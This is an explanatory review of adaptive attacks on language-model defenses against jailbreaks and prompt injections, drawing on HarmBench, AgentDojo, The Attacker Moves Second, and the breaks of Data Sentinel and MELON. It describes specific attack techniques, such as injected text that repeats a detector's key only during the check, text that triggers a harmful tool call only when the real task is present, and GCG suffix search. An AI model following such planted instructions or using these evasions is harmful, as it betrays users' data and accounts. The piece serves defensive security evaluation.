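# Adaptive attacks as a test of language-model defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections

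## Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the case for adaptive testing

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that responds to instructions in ordinary language. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, and companies connect them to mailboxes, calendars and bank accounts so that they can act for a user. Attackers can target both the refusals and this access. Researchers have proposed many defenses, and the papers introducing them often reported that almost no attack got through. Those papers mostly used attacks that already existed, or general-purpose attack programs that nobody had adjusted to the defense. Many more attacks tend to get through when someone designs them for the particular defense under test. Researchers call these adaptive attacks.

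### Who attacks whom

A jailbreak is an input a user gives a model to get it to produce content its developer meant it to refuse. Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about its detective novels and has instructed it never to give away an ending. A reader asks instead for a quiz in which every answer concerns the last chapter, and the chatbot supplies one. The user is the attacker here, and the chatbot's output goes against the publisher's wishes.

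A prompt injection is text planted in material a model reads, such as an email or web page, to divert it from its user's task. Suppose a diner asks an assistant to read the websites of local restaurants and pick one for Friday. One owner has added a sentence to his page, in white text on a white background, instructing any AI system that reads it to rank his restaurant first. The attacker is a third party, and the victim is the diner, who has done nothing unusual.

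Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, make the same distinction and describe the usual harms of each attack. Jailbreaks mostly concern content that could harm the public. Injections target specific users, and the planted text may get an assistant to send out private data, delete files or write emails the user never asked for.

Defenders have tried five broad approaches, sometimes in combination:

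- Added instructions: the developer writes extra text around the request, for example to mark which passages the model should trust, or to repeat the user's task after the untrusted material.
- Retraining: the developer trains the base model (the language model that a defense is added to) further on examples of attacks, so that it learns to resist them.
- Filters: a separate model reads what goes in or what comes out and blocks whatever it classifies as an attack.
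- Hidden checks: the developer relies on something the attacker presumably does not know, such as a code word that the model must repeat after reading a suspect document, and takes a failure to repeat it as a sign of tampering.
- Limits on actions: rules enforced outside the model restrict what an agent, meaning a model that can operate tools, may do, so that for instance nothing it reads in an email can trigger a payment.

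Limits on actions are what "system-level defense" means here. Some authors use the term more widely, for any safeguard outside the model, filters included.

### How defenders usually test

The easiest way to test any of these is a static evaluation. The tester takes a fixed set of attacks, collected before the defense was built or without regard to it, runs them against the defended model and counts how many work. The resulting figure is the attack success rate, or ASR. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it formally. An attack method $g$ produces $N$ test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ meant to elicit a behavior $y$ from a model $f$. The model's reply to $x_i$, of length $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), is $f_T(x_i)$. A judge $c$ returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behavior and 0 if it does not. Then

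$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big).$$

The ASR depends on what is counted. Here $N$ counts individual attempts, but other testers count scenarios and treat a scenario as lost if any attempt in it succeeded. If an attacker makes ten attempts in each of 100 scenarios and succeeds exactly once in every scenario, the ASR is 10% by attempts and 100% by scenarios. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the reply length $T$ alone could also move the ASR by up to 30% when the judge was a simple search for set phrases, as in much early work. This made figures from different papers hard to compare. They settled on 512 tokens and a more robust judge.

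A model can also get an ASR of zero by refusing every request. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give this as one reason testers must measure utility too, meaning how well the defended system still does its legitimate work.

Three benchmarks supply many of the goals that attackers pursue in these tests. HarmBench is the usual one for jailbreaks. It lists 510 behaviors that a model should refuse, ranging from cybercrime and chemical weapons to harassment and copyright violations. Of these, 400 use only text and 110 involve images. It reserves 100 behaviors for tuning and forbids tuning on the other 410. Its first comparison tested 18 automated attack methods against 33 models and defenses and found that no attack or defense was effective in every case.

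*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests prompt injection against agents that use tools. The original release has 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. The agent works in a simulated office, bank, travel service or team chat, and the attacker's text sits where untrusted text would normally appear, such as the body of an email. After the agent finishes, a program inspects the simulated environment to check, for example, whether money has moved. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's task, compared with the original 629.

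In OpenPromptInject, which Yupei Liu and colleagues published in 2024, the user's task and the attacker's task are both ordinary language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text or spotting spam, and neither involves tools. The attack succeeds if the model does the attacker's task instead of the user's.

HarmBench specifies what the attacker wants but leaves the wording open, and AgentDojo specifies where the attacker may write. Testers can write new attacks for either benchmark, but an evaluation becomes static when they use only a ready-made set of attack texts. Debenedetti and colleagues described the attacks in AgentDojo's first release as relatively simple and hoped that others would add better ones, but many testers ran only the supplied attacks and reported the result.

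Despite earlier warnings, most safety benchmarks still test the defender against a fixed pool of attacks, according to *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026). In the paper's 21 scenarios, an attacking model reads the defender's earlier replies and adjusts its attacks. When the researchers scored only the first attack, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 0 and 1%, which many papers would treat as a successful defense.

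### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers had faced this problem before with image classifiers, programs that sort images into categories. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered so slightly that a person sees the same thing, but the classifier gets it wrong. In the usual setting for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), as Carlini (2024) explains in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*. By his own count, Nicholas Carlini, now at the AI company Anthropic, has broken more than 30 published defenses against adversarial examples.

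The standard attack is a search guided by calculus. The attacker writes down a loss $L$, a number that grows as the classifier moves away from the correct label $y$, and computes its gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel raises $L$ fastest. Then the attacker takes a step of size $\alpha$ in that direction and repeats:

$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{normalize}(\nabla_{x_i}L(x_i,y))\big).$$

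The projection $\mathrm{Proj}$ keeps the image within the permitted distance of the original. After several hundred steps, the image is usually an adversarial example. Adapting the attack to a defense mostly means choosing a loss that takes the defense into account.

By 2017 many defenders had turned from classifying adversarial images correctly to detecting and rejecting them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers. One was a digit classifier retrained with an eleventh category for adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner first ran a strong attack on the original classifier, simulating an attacker who did not know about the detector, and the retrained classifier caught 98.5% of the resulting images. They then ran the same attack on the retrained classifier, and it succeeded every time with only about 10% more distortion.

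The other nine detectors had similar results. Against attacks tailored to them, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Six were significantly weaker than their designers believed, even against attacks that didn't take them into account. This evidence suggests that static tests have some value, because they weed out such defenses with little effort, but passing one is only a minimum requirement.

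The standard attack follows a gradient, so a defense can look strong merely by disrupting the gradient, even though other search methods can still find adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine defenses at that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference, that claimed security against an attacker with full access but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of them relied on disrupted gradients. Some used operations, such as rounding, that have no useful gradient. Others added randomness, which changed the gradient's direction at each step, or chained so many computations that the gradient exploded or vanished.

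An attacker can work around each of these. For rounding and similar operations, the attacker runs the defense normally but computes the gradient using a smooth function that approximates the operation. For randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. For the long chains, the attacker uses a change of variables that makes the gradient usable. With these methods, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defenses completely and the other partially, in each case under the rules set in that defense's paper.

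Athalye and colleagues' sample included nearly all the defenses from one conference, which makes it better evidence about the field than a selection of weak cases would be. One exception to the failures was adversarial training, in which the developer generates new attacks against the model at every stage of its training. Under attack, a model trained this way still correctly classified 47% of images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, and Athalye and colleagues found no reason to dispute the claims made for the method.

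Defenders adopted adaptive testing, at least in form. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defenses with an adaptive evaluation rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether the new defenses were any better, they picked thirteen from recent leading conferences, covering a range of ideas. They circumvented all thirteen, although almost all the defenders had tried adaptive attacks of their own.

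The defenders' mistakes were mostly in their methods. They often took an attack that had broken an earlier defense and ran it unchanged against the new one, or they optimized a loss that was such a poor proxy for success that even a perfect optimizer could have failed. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defenders had used. Because no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defenses, they concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a ready-made standard test.

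Four years later, a small mistake undermined the evaluation of Sabre, a defense that cleans up an image before classifying it. Diallo and Patras presented Sabre at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top security conference, and reported that it cut the success of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found that their evaluation code used the substitution trick that Athalye and colleagues had devised for defenses without usable gradients. Sabre's cleaning step already had a usable gradient, and the substitute discarded it.

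Carlini removed the substitute by editing one line. Robust accuracy, the share of images the model still classifies correctly under attack, fell to 0% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST it fell below 5%, and to 0% when he ran the attack for 100 steps instead of the original seven. Diallo and Patras released three further versions of the code, and Carlini broke each on CIFAR-10 with another one-line change. In the last round he put a minus sign in front of the step size, which reversed the attack's direction and reduced accuracy to 4%, below random guessing.

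The two sides also disagreed about what "adaptive" means. Diallo and Patras replied that they had meant choosing the most effective attack for each image from a set of existing ones, and that attacks designed specifically against Sabre were outside the scope of their paper. Carlini quotes the established meaning, an attack "adapted to the specific details of the defense", from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of recommendations for testing image defenses. Under Diallo and Patras's definition, a defense can pass an "adaptive" test even if nobody has designed an attack specifically against it.

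Carlini is an author of all these studies, so the history may reflect one group's standards more than the state of the field. The attacks are easy to check, though. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the team behind each of the thirteen defenses before submitting their paper; twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and one did not answer. The Sabre team also conceded the first break.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

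The insistence on adaptive attacks is based on an old rule of cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in *La cryptographie militaire* that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows exactly how it works. Only the key, which users can change whenever they like, should need to stay secret. Designs leak because enemies capture equipment, employees change sides, and patient observers can work out a good deal from the outside. If security depends on a secret design, one leak ends it for everyone who uses the system.

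For language models, the principle means that testers should assume the attacker knows which defense is in place. Nasr and colleagues assume this, and also that the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they want to measure the strength of the defense rather than the limitations of a particular attacker. Real attackers often know much less, which matters when estimating near-term harm. But their ignorance is a weak basis for a published claim of robustness, because publication tells attackers how the defense works.

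The principle is harder to apply to hidden checks. A code word that the system draws at random for every request resembles a key, so the defender may legitimately keep it secret. But the fact that the system asks for a code word, and what it does with the answer, are part of the design. A fair test gives the attacker the design but not the code word.

Athalye and colleagues state in their 2018 paper that an attacker has to find only one way through a defense, while a defender has to show that no way exists. Experiments cannot show this, so the best a tester can do is try very hard to break the defense and, if they fail, report how hard they tried.

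### What text changes

For a while, researchers tried to apply the methods from image classifiers directly to language models. Rando and colleagues argue that the problem has become harder to define, solve and evaluate, and three of their reasons matter most for testing defenses.

Text is harder to optimize than images because it is discrete. An attacker can change a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51, and the gradient indicates whether that helps. Words don't allow such small steps, so the attacker has to estimate which replacements look promising and then test them, and the estimates are poor. Rando and colleagues describe the optimization as extremely inefficient and close to random search. Automated attacks easily beat people on images, but skilled people have often beaten them on text by spreading a request over several turns, inventing characters or using con artists' techniques. These methods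 are hard to express as a loss function. The failure of a generic optimizer is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

There is also no agreed standard for which prompts count as valid attacks. Attacks on image classifiers limit how much the pixels may change, because if the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, the classifier would be right to answer "dog" and the attack would reveal no flaw. Jailbreaks have no equivalent limit. The developer wants the model to refuse harmful content whatever the prompt looks like, so the attacker may write anything, at any length. Some limits would still be sensible. If a user pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the model has added nothing, and few people would consider the result a meaningful jailbreak.

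Without a bound on the attacker's inputs, impossible results are harder to spot. The Sabre paper reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST against an attacker who could change every pixel by 0.5. Carlini points out that such an attacker can turn every image the same uniform gray, and with ten digits to choose from, no classifier can then be right more than 10% of the time. A reader could tell, without running any code, that the reported figure was impossible. Readers can't check a claim that a chatbot's defense holds attacks to a 1% success rate in the same way, because the claim doesn't refer to a set of permitted inputs and describes only the attacks that the tester happened to run.

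Success is also harder to define for jailbreaks than for attacks on image classifiers, because a label is either right or wrong, while whether a reply is harmful is a judgment. Testers commonly leave that judgment to another language model, which can make mistakes or be fooled by an attack itself. Success is easier to check for prompt injections against agents, since a program can verify whether an email was sent or a payment was made. Rando and colleagues still list injection among the problems with ill-defined success, but for a benchmark such as AgentDojo, where every attack has one concrete goal, the difficulty seems much smaller than for jailbreaks.

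### *The Attacker Moves Second*

Nasr and colleagues evaluated language-model defenses using the kind of test that the image researchers had arrived at. Their paper appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and is on the program of USENIX Security 2026, another leading security conference. The program lists fourteen authors, including Carlini and Tramèr, from three competing AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google with Google DeepMind), ETH Zurich, Northeastern University and two smaller organizations.

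They chose twelve recent defenses: three that add instructions, three that retrain the model, four filters and two hidden checks. The set included no defenses that limit an agent's actions. They tested these defenses with four families of attack. The first follows estimated gradients, as in attacks on image models. The second uses reinforcement learning to train another language model, which proposes attacks and improves based on their scores. The third is a search method that derives new attacks from the more successful earlier ones. The fourth relies on people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition. They adjusted existing attacks to each defense and ran them for longer, and they stress that they were not trying to invent a better attack.

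The ASR came out above 90% for most of the twelve defenses. The original papers had mostly reported rates near zero.

The attack success rates are not comparable across defenses, because for each one the authors chose the attack they thought most likely to work and ran it on the benchmark that the defense's designers had used. They also selected the twelve defenses to cover a variety of techniques, so the sample supports the claim that all four approaches have failed in prominent cases, but it cannot show what share of all published defenses would fail. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that these had not merely fooled the automatic scoring, and one working attack is enough to show that a defense can be broken.

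Nasr and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that adaptive testing of language-model defenses is in a strictly worse state than adaptive testing was in adversarial machine learning a decade earlier. By Tramèr and colleagues' count, hardly any image defense had faced an adaptive attack as late as 2017, so testing could hardly have become worse. It does compare badly with 2020, when nearly every new image defense came with an adaptive test, however flawed. The language-model papers that followed mostly went back to fixed lists of old attacks, although the field still had the expertise to do better. David Wagner, who helped break the ten detectors in 2017 and the ICLR defenses in 2018, co-authored StruQ, one of the twelve defenses that failed. Chawin Sitawarin also co-authored StruQ and then helped break it.

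The authors deliberately did not try to establish how much effort it takes to break each defense. They gave their attackers generous computing resources because they wanted to know whether each defense could be beaten. A defense that falls only after days of computation may still stop a casual attacker, and the authors consider filters useful against unsophisticated attempts, though this is weaker protection than the near-zero figures suggested.

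## What the attacker knows and can access

A threat model states what an attacker wants, can do and knows. An attack success rate means little without one, because a defense that stops attackers who don't know how it works may fail against someone who has read the paper describing it. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defenses against both kinds of attacker.

### Access to the model

They distinguish three levels of access:

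- White-box: the attacker has the model's weights, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients.
- Black-box with scores: the attacker can send any input and receives the model's output along with the probabilities it assigned to the possible tokens.
- Black-box with text only: the attacker can send any input but receives only the reply.

The gradient methods from image research need white-box access. Scores are useful because they show progress before an attack works. Suppose a model refuses two versions of a request in identical words, but the probability of the reply the attacker wants is 0.01% for the first version and 2% for the second. An attacker with scores can see that the new wording helped, while one who sees only text has to find a substitute, for example by asking another language model to grade each reply.

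Most real targets offer black-box access at best. According to *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), the most capable and widely used models are proprietary, so nearly all their attackers lack access to the weights.

These levels fit a user typing into a chatbot. Someone who plants a prompt injection may have even less access. In *MELON*, a defense for agents, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker can change only the websites, emails or files that the agent retrieves, and never sees the model's inputs or outputs. This is reasonable during an attack on a stranger's mailbox, but it may not hold during preparation, because the attacker could open an account with the same assistant, send messages to their own mailbox and watch what happens.

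### Knowledge of the defense

An attacker's access to the model is separate from their knowledge of the defense. Someone may have an open model's weights without knowing that a company using the model has put a filter in front of it. A former employee of that company may know exactly how the filter works but have only the access that any customer has.

Nasr and colleagues tested attackers that differed in what they knew and what they could access. The table omits the gradient-based attack, one of their four kinds, because they used it against only one defense.

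| Attacker | Feedback during the attack | Information about the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The system's replies, and a score based partly on token probabilities | The method section of the defense paper |
| Search | Replies and a grade from 1 to 10; for filters, also the filter's confidence score and verdict | For MELON, none in one test, and the paper and implementation in another |
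| People | A live view of the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and whether the attack worked | No notice that a defense might be present; even the model's name was a pseudonym |

Giving attackers the filter scores is generous, but it is realistic for three of the four filters, which anyone can download and run. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. The human attackers knew the least about the defenses, although they could watch the agent live, which a real injection attacker usually can't do. Nasr and colleagues still recommend that companies give human testers the details of every defense in the system.

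An attacker can also learn about a defense from its responses. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing injection defenses, includes an attack that needs only black-box feedback. If the defense returns a warning or deletes the planted text, a language model rewrites the text to be less conspicuous. If the text gets through but the base model ignores it, the language model makes it more insistent. The attacker doesn't need documentation of the defense, but must be able to tell whether the defense blocked the text or the base model ignored it.

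### Data Sentinel and the random key

Two of the twelve defenses rely on the attacker not knowing something, so they are a good test of how much secrecy is worth.

Data Sentinel checks a document before an application reads it. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, built it on an older method called known-answer detection. A separate detector model receives an instruction to repeat a random string, the key, and to ignore the text that follows. The suspect document comes next. An injection in it tends to divert the detector, and then the key doesn't appear. With $g$ for the detector, $s_d(k)$ for the instruction containing the key $k$, and $\Vert$ for joining two texts, the rule is

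$$x \text{ is contaminated if } k \notin g\big(s_d(k)\,\Vert\,x\big).$$

The method detects injected text by whether it hijacks the detector, so a detector that is easier to hijack should be a better detector. Liu and colleagues therefore trained theirs to be more vulnerable. In each round, a program optimized injected text to make both the detector repeat the key and the application do the attacker's task. They then retrained the detector to fail to repeat the key when given such text but still repeat it for clean documents. Three rounds took about three hours on one graphics processor. Tested against nine existing attacks, the detector raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of the contaminated documents.

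Their threat model gave the attacker the application's instruction and data, the weights of both models, and the wording of the detector's instruction. Only the key stayed secret, which they defended as a standard assumption in cryptography. On paper, this satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle.

They also ran three adaptive attacks, two written by hand and one that optimized the document against randomly drawn stand-in keys. The detector missed at most 6% of these, except when the user's task and the attacker's task were both sentiment analysis, where it missed 87%. Liu and colleagues explain that such an injection is an adversarial example, which changes the answer to the user's task without introducing a different task, and that adversarial examples are notoriously hard to detect.

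Later that year, Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, broke the whole approach using neither the models' weights nor optimization. Detection rates fell to as low as 1.5%, and the application did the attacker's task in up to 88% of cases.

The attacker didn't need to know the key, because the detector receives it in the same input as the attacker's text. The injected text can tell the detector to repeat the key if the checking instruction is present and to do the attacker's task otherwise. The detector then repeats the key during the check, as it should. When the application reads the same document, there is no checking instruction, so it does the attacker's task. Liu and colleagues had assumed that an injection would always pull the detector away from its instruction. Choudhary and colleagues point out that the detector's extra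 training made this weakness easier to exploit, because it made the detector more likely to follow the attacker's instructions.

One of Liu and colleagues' handwritten attacks had already used much the same idea, and their detector caught it nearly every time. They had the right idea but apparently gave up on it too soon. An attack that fails with one wording may succeed with another, so testers have good reason to keep varying it.

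Nasr and colleagues broke Data Sentinel in another way. They took two tasks from the original evaluation, sentiment analysis and spam detection, and tried to make a model assigned one of them do the other. Their attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, reached over 80% accuracy in both directions. This figure measures how well the hijacked model did the attacker's task, so it isn't an ASR, and guessing on a task such as spam detection would score well above zero. A more useful comparison is with an undefended model, whose accuracy was about the same. In the example they print, the user asked about sentiment, but the injected text makes spam detection the main task and treats sentiment only as a clue. Nasr and colleagues think that redefining the task in this way could be very hard to detect.

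The attacker's score in their setup included the probability that the detector would output the secret key, which an outsider shouldn't be able to measure. But Liu and colleagues' own threat model gives the attacker the detector's weights, so the attacker could draw a random key and compute the same score with it. Using the real key therefore probably made little difference.

### MELON and the second run

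Zhu and colleagues designed MELON for agents that use tools. They noticed that when an injection succeeds, the agent's next action depends mostly on the text it has retrieved, and hardly at all on what the user asked for. If $T$ is the user's task, $A_{1:t}$ the agent's actions up to step $t$, and $O_{1:t}$ the retrieved text, including the injection, then

$$P(A_{t+1}\mid T, A_{1:t}, O_{1:t}) \approx P(A_{t+1}\mid O_{1:t}).$$

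MELON therefore runs the model a second time at every step, replacing the user's task with a neutral request, such as to summarize the retrieved text and carry out any instructions in it. MELON records the tool calls from this second run. If a call in the real run is similar enough to a recorded one, MELON stops the agent before it can act. It keeps the recorded calls from all earlier steps, because in the real run the agent may finish the user's task before it starts on the attacker's.

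MELON turns each call into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and raises an alarm when the similarity between calls exceeds 0.8. With emails, for example, it compares the recipients and ignores the content, so two emails to the same address match.

The defense roughly doubles the number of model calls. Zhu and colleagues reported that it reduced the average attack success rate over four ready-made attacks from 16.06% to 0.24% on OpenAI's GPT-4o and from 28.50% to 1.27% on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Without an attack, the share of user tasks that the agent completed fell from 80% to 68% on GPT-4o and from 75% to 64% on Llama.

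MELON works only if an injection causes the same tool call in both runs. Nasr and colleagues describe this as an implicit reliance on the attacker not knowing the neutral request, which seems too narrow. Zhu and colleagues print an example of the request in their paper, and when they tried four other versions, the attack success rate stayed between 0.95% and 1.43%. The exact wording was therefore never much of a secret, and randomizing it for every run would probably not help. The more important fact is that the second run omits the user's real task, because an attacker who knows this can write text that triggers the harmful call only when that task is present.

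Nasr and colleagues tested how knowledge of a defense affects an attack, using Llama-3.3-70B and MELON, a defense that compares the agent's real run with a second run. With no explicit knowledge of MELON, their search attack reached an attack success rate of 76%, counted by scenarios, because it found by chance texts that triggered the harmful call only in the real run. When they gave the search the MELON paper and implementation, it quickly found text that made the agent behave differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

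They also report results for other base models. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which an attack succeeded, first for one ready-made attack from the AgentDojo benchmark and then for the search, which had up to 800 queries per scenario. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama retrained to resist injections.

| Base model | Ready-made attack, no defense | Ready-made attack, MELON | Search, no defense | Search, MELON |
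|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 0% | 100% | 89% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 23% | 100% | 95% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 0% | 96% | 84% |

MELON stops the ready-made attack on three of the four models, although that attack already failed on GPT-5 Mini without the defense. Against the search, MELON lowers the ASR by 4 to 12 percentage points.

The 23% on Llama is strange, because Zhu and colleagues reported no more than 2.86% for any of their four attacks on that model. Nasr and colleagues used 80 scenarios and left out the banking tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

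Zhu and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee for an extended version of MELON, which uses $n$ different neutral requests and averages the resulting similarity scores. If $\mu_V$ is the expected similarity when there is an injection and $\theta$ is the alarm threshold, the probability of missing the injection is at most

$$\exp\!\big(-2n(\mu_V-\theta)^2\big), \quad \text{provided that } \mu_V>\theta.$$

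With $\mu_V = 0.7$, $\theta = 0.5$ and 100 requests, this comes to about 0.03%. The proof covers random error but not an attacker who is trying to defeat the check. It requires $\mu_V$ to stay above $\theta$, and an attacker whose text makes the two runs differ can push $\mu_V$ below that threshold. The formula also treats the 100 checks as independent, but text that reacts to the absence of the user's task would defeat all of them at once.

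MELON also shows why access and knowledge need separate treatment. Zhu and colleagues left out white-box attacks because most agents run on commercial models whose weights are private, which was a reasonable decision about access. But the search attack used neither weights nor gradients, and the second test gave it a description of the defense.

### How realistic is an informed attacker?

The main objection to tests like these is that real attackers work under much worse conditions. Companies rarely publish how their filters work. According to Rando and colleagues, companies also update their models without announcing it, so even a careful outsider may not know which version they are attacking. A provider can log queries and close the account of anyone who sends hundreds of suspicious ones. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* lists the risk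 of being flagged among the reasons attacks should use few queries, and it calls the amount of computation in Nasr and colleagues' attacks unrealistic. Someone who sends an injection to a stranger may get one try and never find out whether it worked.

Secrecy helps, at least for a while. Rando and colleagues are mostly critical of it, but they accept that complicated and partly hidden defenses have clearly protected users from harmful content. A 95% attack success rate achieved by an attacker with the source code is probably too pessimistic as a guide to how many people an attack will harm next month.

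However, secret details can leak or be published. Liu and colleagues' nine existing attacks include one designed to make an application reveal its developer's hidden instruction. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) examines the same problem in deployed products and tests a defense against tailored attempts, such as asking for the instructions in encoded form. Researchers also publish the details of defenses. *MetaPI* (2026), a method for building injection benchmarks, includes MELON among its defenses, and its appendix describes MELON's second run step by step, including what happens after an alarm. A company can hide its use of a published defense, but attackers can still read how the defense works.

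An attacker can also leave less evidence in the target's query logs by developing an attack on a similar model and using the real system only at the end. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* recommends this to reduce queries to the target. Its own method, which trains a language model to write jailbreaks, also did considerably better than earlier attacks against a commercial service with an undisclosed detector, without being adapted to that detector. This suggests that an attacker can make progress against a filter without knowing how it works, but because the result only compares attacks, it doesn't show how much the detector's secrecy helped the defense.

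Tests of MELON give the most direct measurement of how much an attacker gains from knowing the defense, because the researchers ran much the same attack with and without that knowledge. Without it, the success rate was 19 percentage points lower, but the attack still succeeded in about three quarters of the scenarios. The 19-point difference is a rough figure, because it comes from one defense on one base model and Nasr and colleagues mention that results vary a lot between runs of the search. The uninformed search also received replies from the defended system, which a real injection attacker might not get. Even so, keeping the defense secret would have helped very little here.

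Rando and colleagues think that papers should say whether they are studying real-world security or trying to advance scientific understanding, since the two call for different standards. That would settle part of the dispute, because Kerckhoffs's principle applies to claims that a defense is robust, while researchers estimating near-term risk can reasonably assume a less informed attacker as long as they state the assumption. Reporting results for both kinds of attacker, as Nasr and colleagues did for MELON, takes one more experiment and shows how much of the protection would disappear if the design leaked.

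An attacker can know a defense's design without having the model's weights. If the defense protects a proprietary model, a black-box test is reasonable, and the authors can limit their claim to attackers without the weights. If the base model or the detector is open, attackers can get its weights, so a black-box test alone is not justified.

A defense paper can cover most of this in a paragraph. For an imaginary detector that protects an email assistant, it might read:

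> The attacker wants the assistant to send the user's private data to an outside address. The attacker can write emails and web pages that the assistant reads, but cannot change the user's request or the developer's instructions. The attacker knows our whole design, including the source code, the detector's weights and the wording of every prompt. Only the code word is secret, and the system draws a new one for each document. The base model is proprietary, so the attacker does not have its weights. The attacker can practice on an identical copy of the system and see its replies, its tool calls and the detector's score. Our claim of robustness applies to this attacker. We report separate results for an attacker who does not know the detector exists and receives no feedback, to estimate the risk from casual attacks.

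## How automated attacks search for a working input

Once a tester has decided what the attacker knows, the attacker still has to find a text that works. Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as versions of one loop with four steps:

1. Propose: write one or more candidate inputs.
2. Score: try them on the defended system and measure how close each came to the goal.
3. Select: keep the most promising candidates.
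4. Update: use the results to change the candidates, or whatever writes them, and return to the first step.

Automated attacks differ mainly in what they update. Gradient methods change the tokens of a single text, reinforcement learning changes the weights of a model that writes attack texts, and search methods add to a pool of past attempts.

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense can't count as robust if even one version of the loop breaks it. But an attack success rate of zero doesn't prove that a defense is robust. The defense may be strong, or the attack's scores may have carried too little information for the loop to make progress.

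### Gradient methods

For language models, the usual loss measures how unlikely the model is to give a particular reply. The attacker chooses a target $t$ of $T$ tokens, often an opening in which the model agrees to the request, and looks for a suffix $x$ that makes this reply likely when added to the prompt. If $C(x)$ is the complete input including the suffix, the loss in *Claudini* (2026), a study of these attacks, is

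$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p\big(t_i \mid C(x),\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}\big).$$

It falls toward zero as the model becomes certain to produce the target.

The model represents every token as a list of numbers, and the gradient shows how to shift those numbers to reduce the loss. But the shifted list almost never matches a real token, and rounding it to the nearest one can undo the improvement. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the gradient only to shortlist promising replacement tokens for each position in the suffix. At each step it makes a new shortlist, runs the model on a batch of the resulting suffixes, and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

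With 500 steps and 512 candidates per step, GCG runs the model 256,000 times to produce a 20-token suffix. An attack on an image classifier usually needs a few hundred steps in total. An attacker who has the model's weights can do these runs in private. Anyone else has to find the suffix on an open model and hope that it also works on the target, but according to *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, such suffixes transfer poorly to defended models.

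Nasr and colleagues call current gradient methods unreliable, only partly because of the computation they require. Small changes in wording can change a model's behavior greatly and unpredictably, so the gradient at one text is a poor predictor of how similar texts will perform. The methods also need a lot of tuning. The loss is also a poor measure of success, because a model can begin by agreeing and then write nothing harmful. If a separate filter sits in front of the model, the attacker may have no gradient for the system as a whole. Nasr and colleagues generally recommend attacks that work directly on text.

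*Claudini* suggests that some of this unreliability came from the algorithms and could be fixed. The researchers gave coding agents such as Claude Code more than 30 published attack algorithms, their results, and a fixed amount of compute, and had the agents write better ones. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. Each algorithm optimized a suffix on one harmful query, and the researchers then tried that suffix on 40 others. The best published algorithm succeeded on 47.5% of them and the best agent-written one on 80%. The published algorithm had overfitted, reaching a loss of 0.02 on its own query but 0.91 on the others, while the agent-written one reached 0.13 and 0.23.

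Other agent-written algorithms, developed on three unrelated models, made Meta SecAlign 70B produce a fixed word in every test, compared with 82% of tests for the best tuned existing method. Forcing one fixed word suits this loss unusually well, and it is a much narrower goal than getting an agent to move money. The agents also needed the weights throughout, so their work doesn't help a tester with only black-box access.

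### Reinforcement learning

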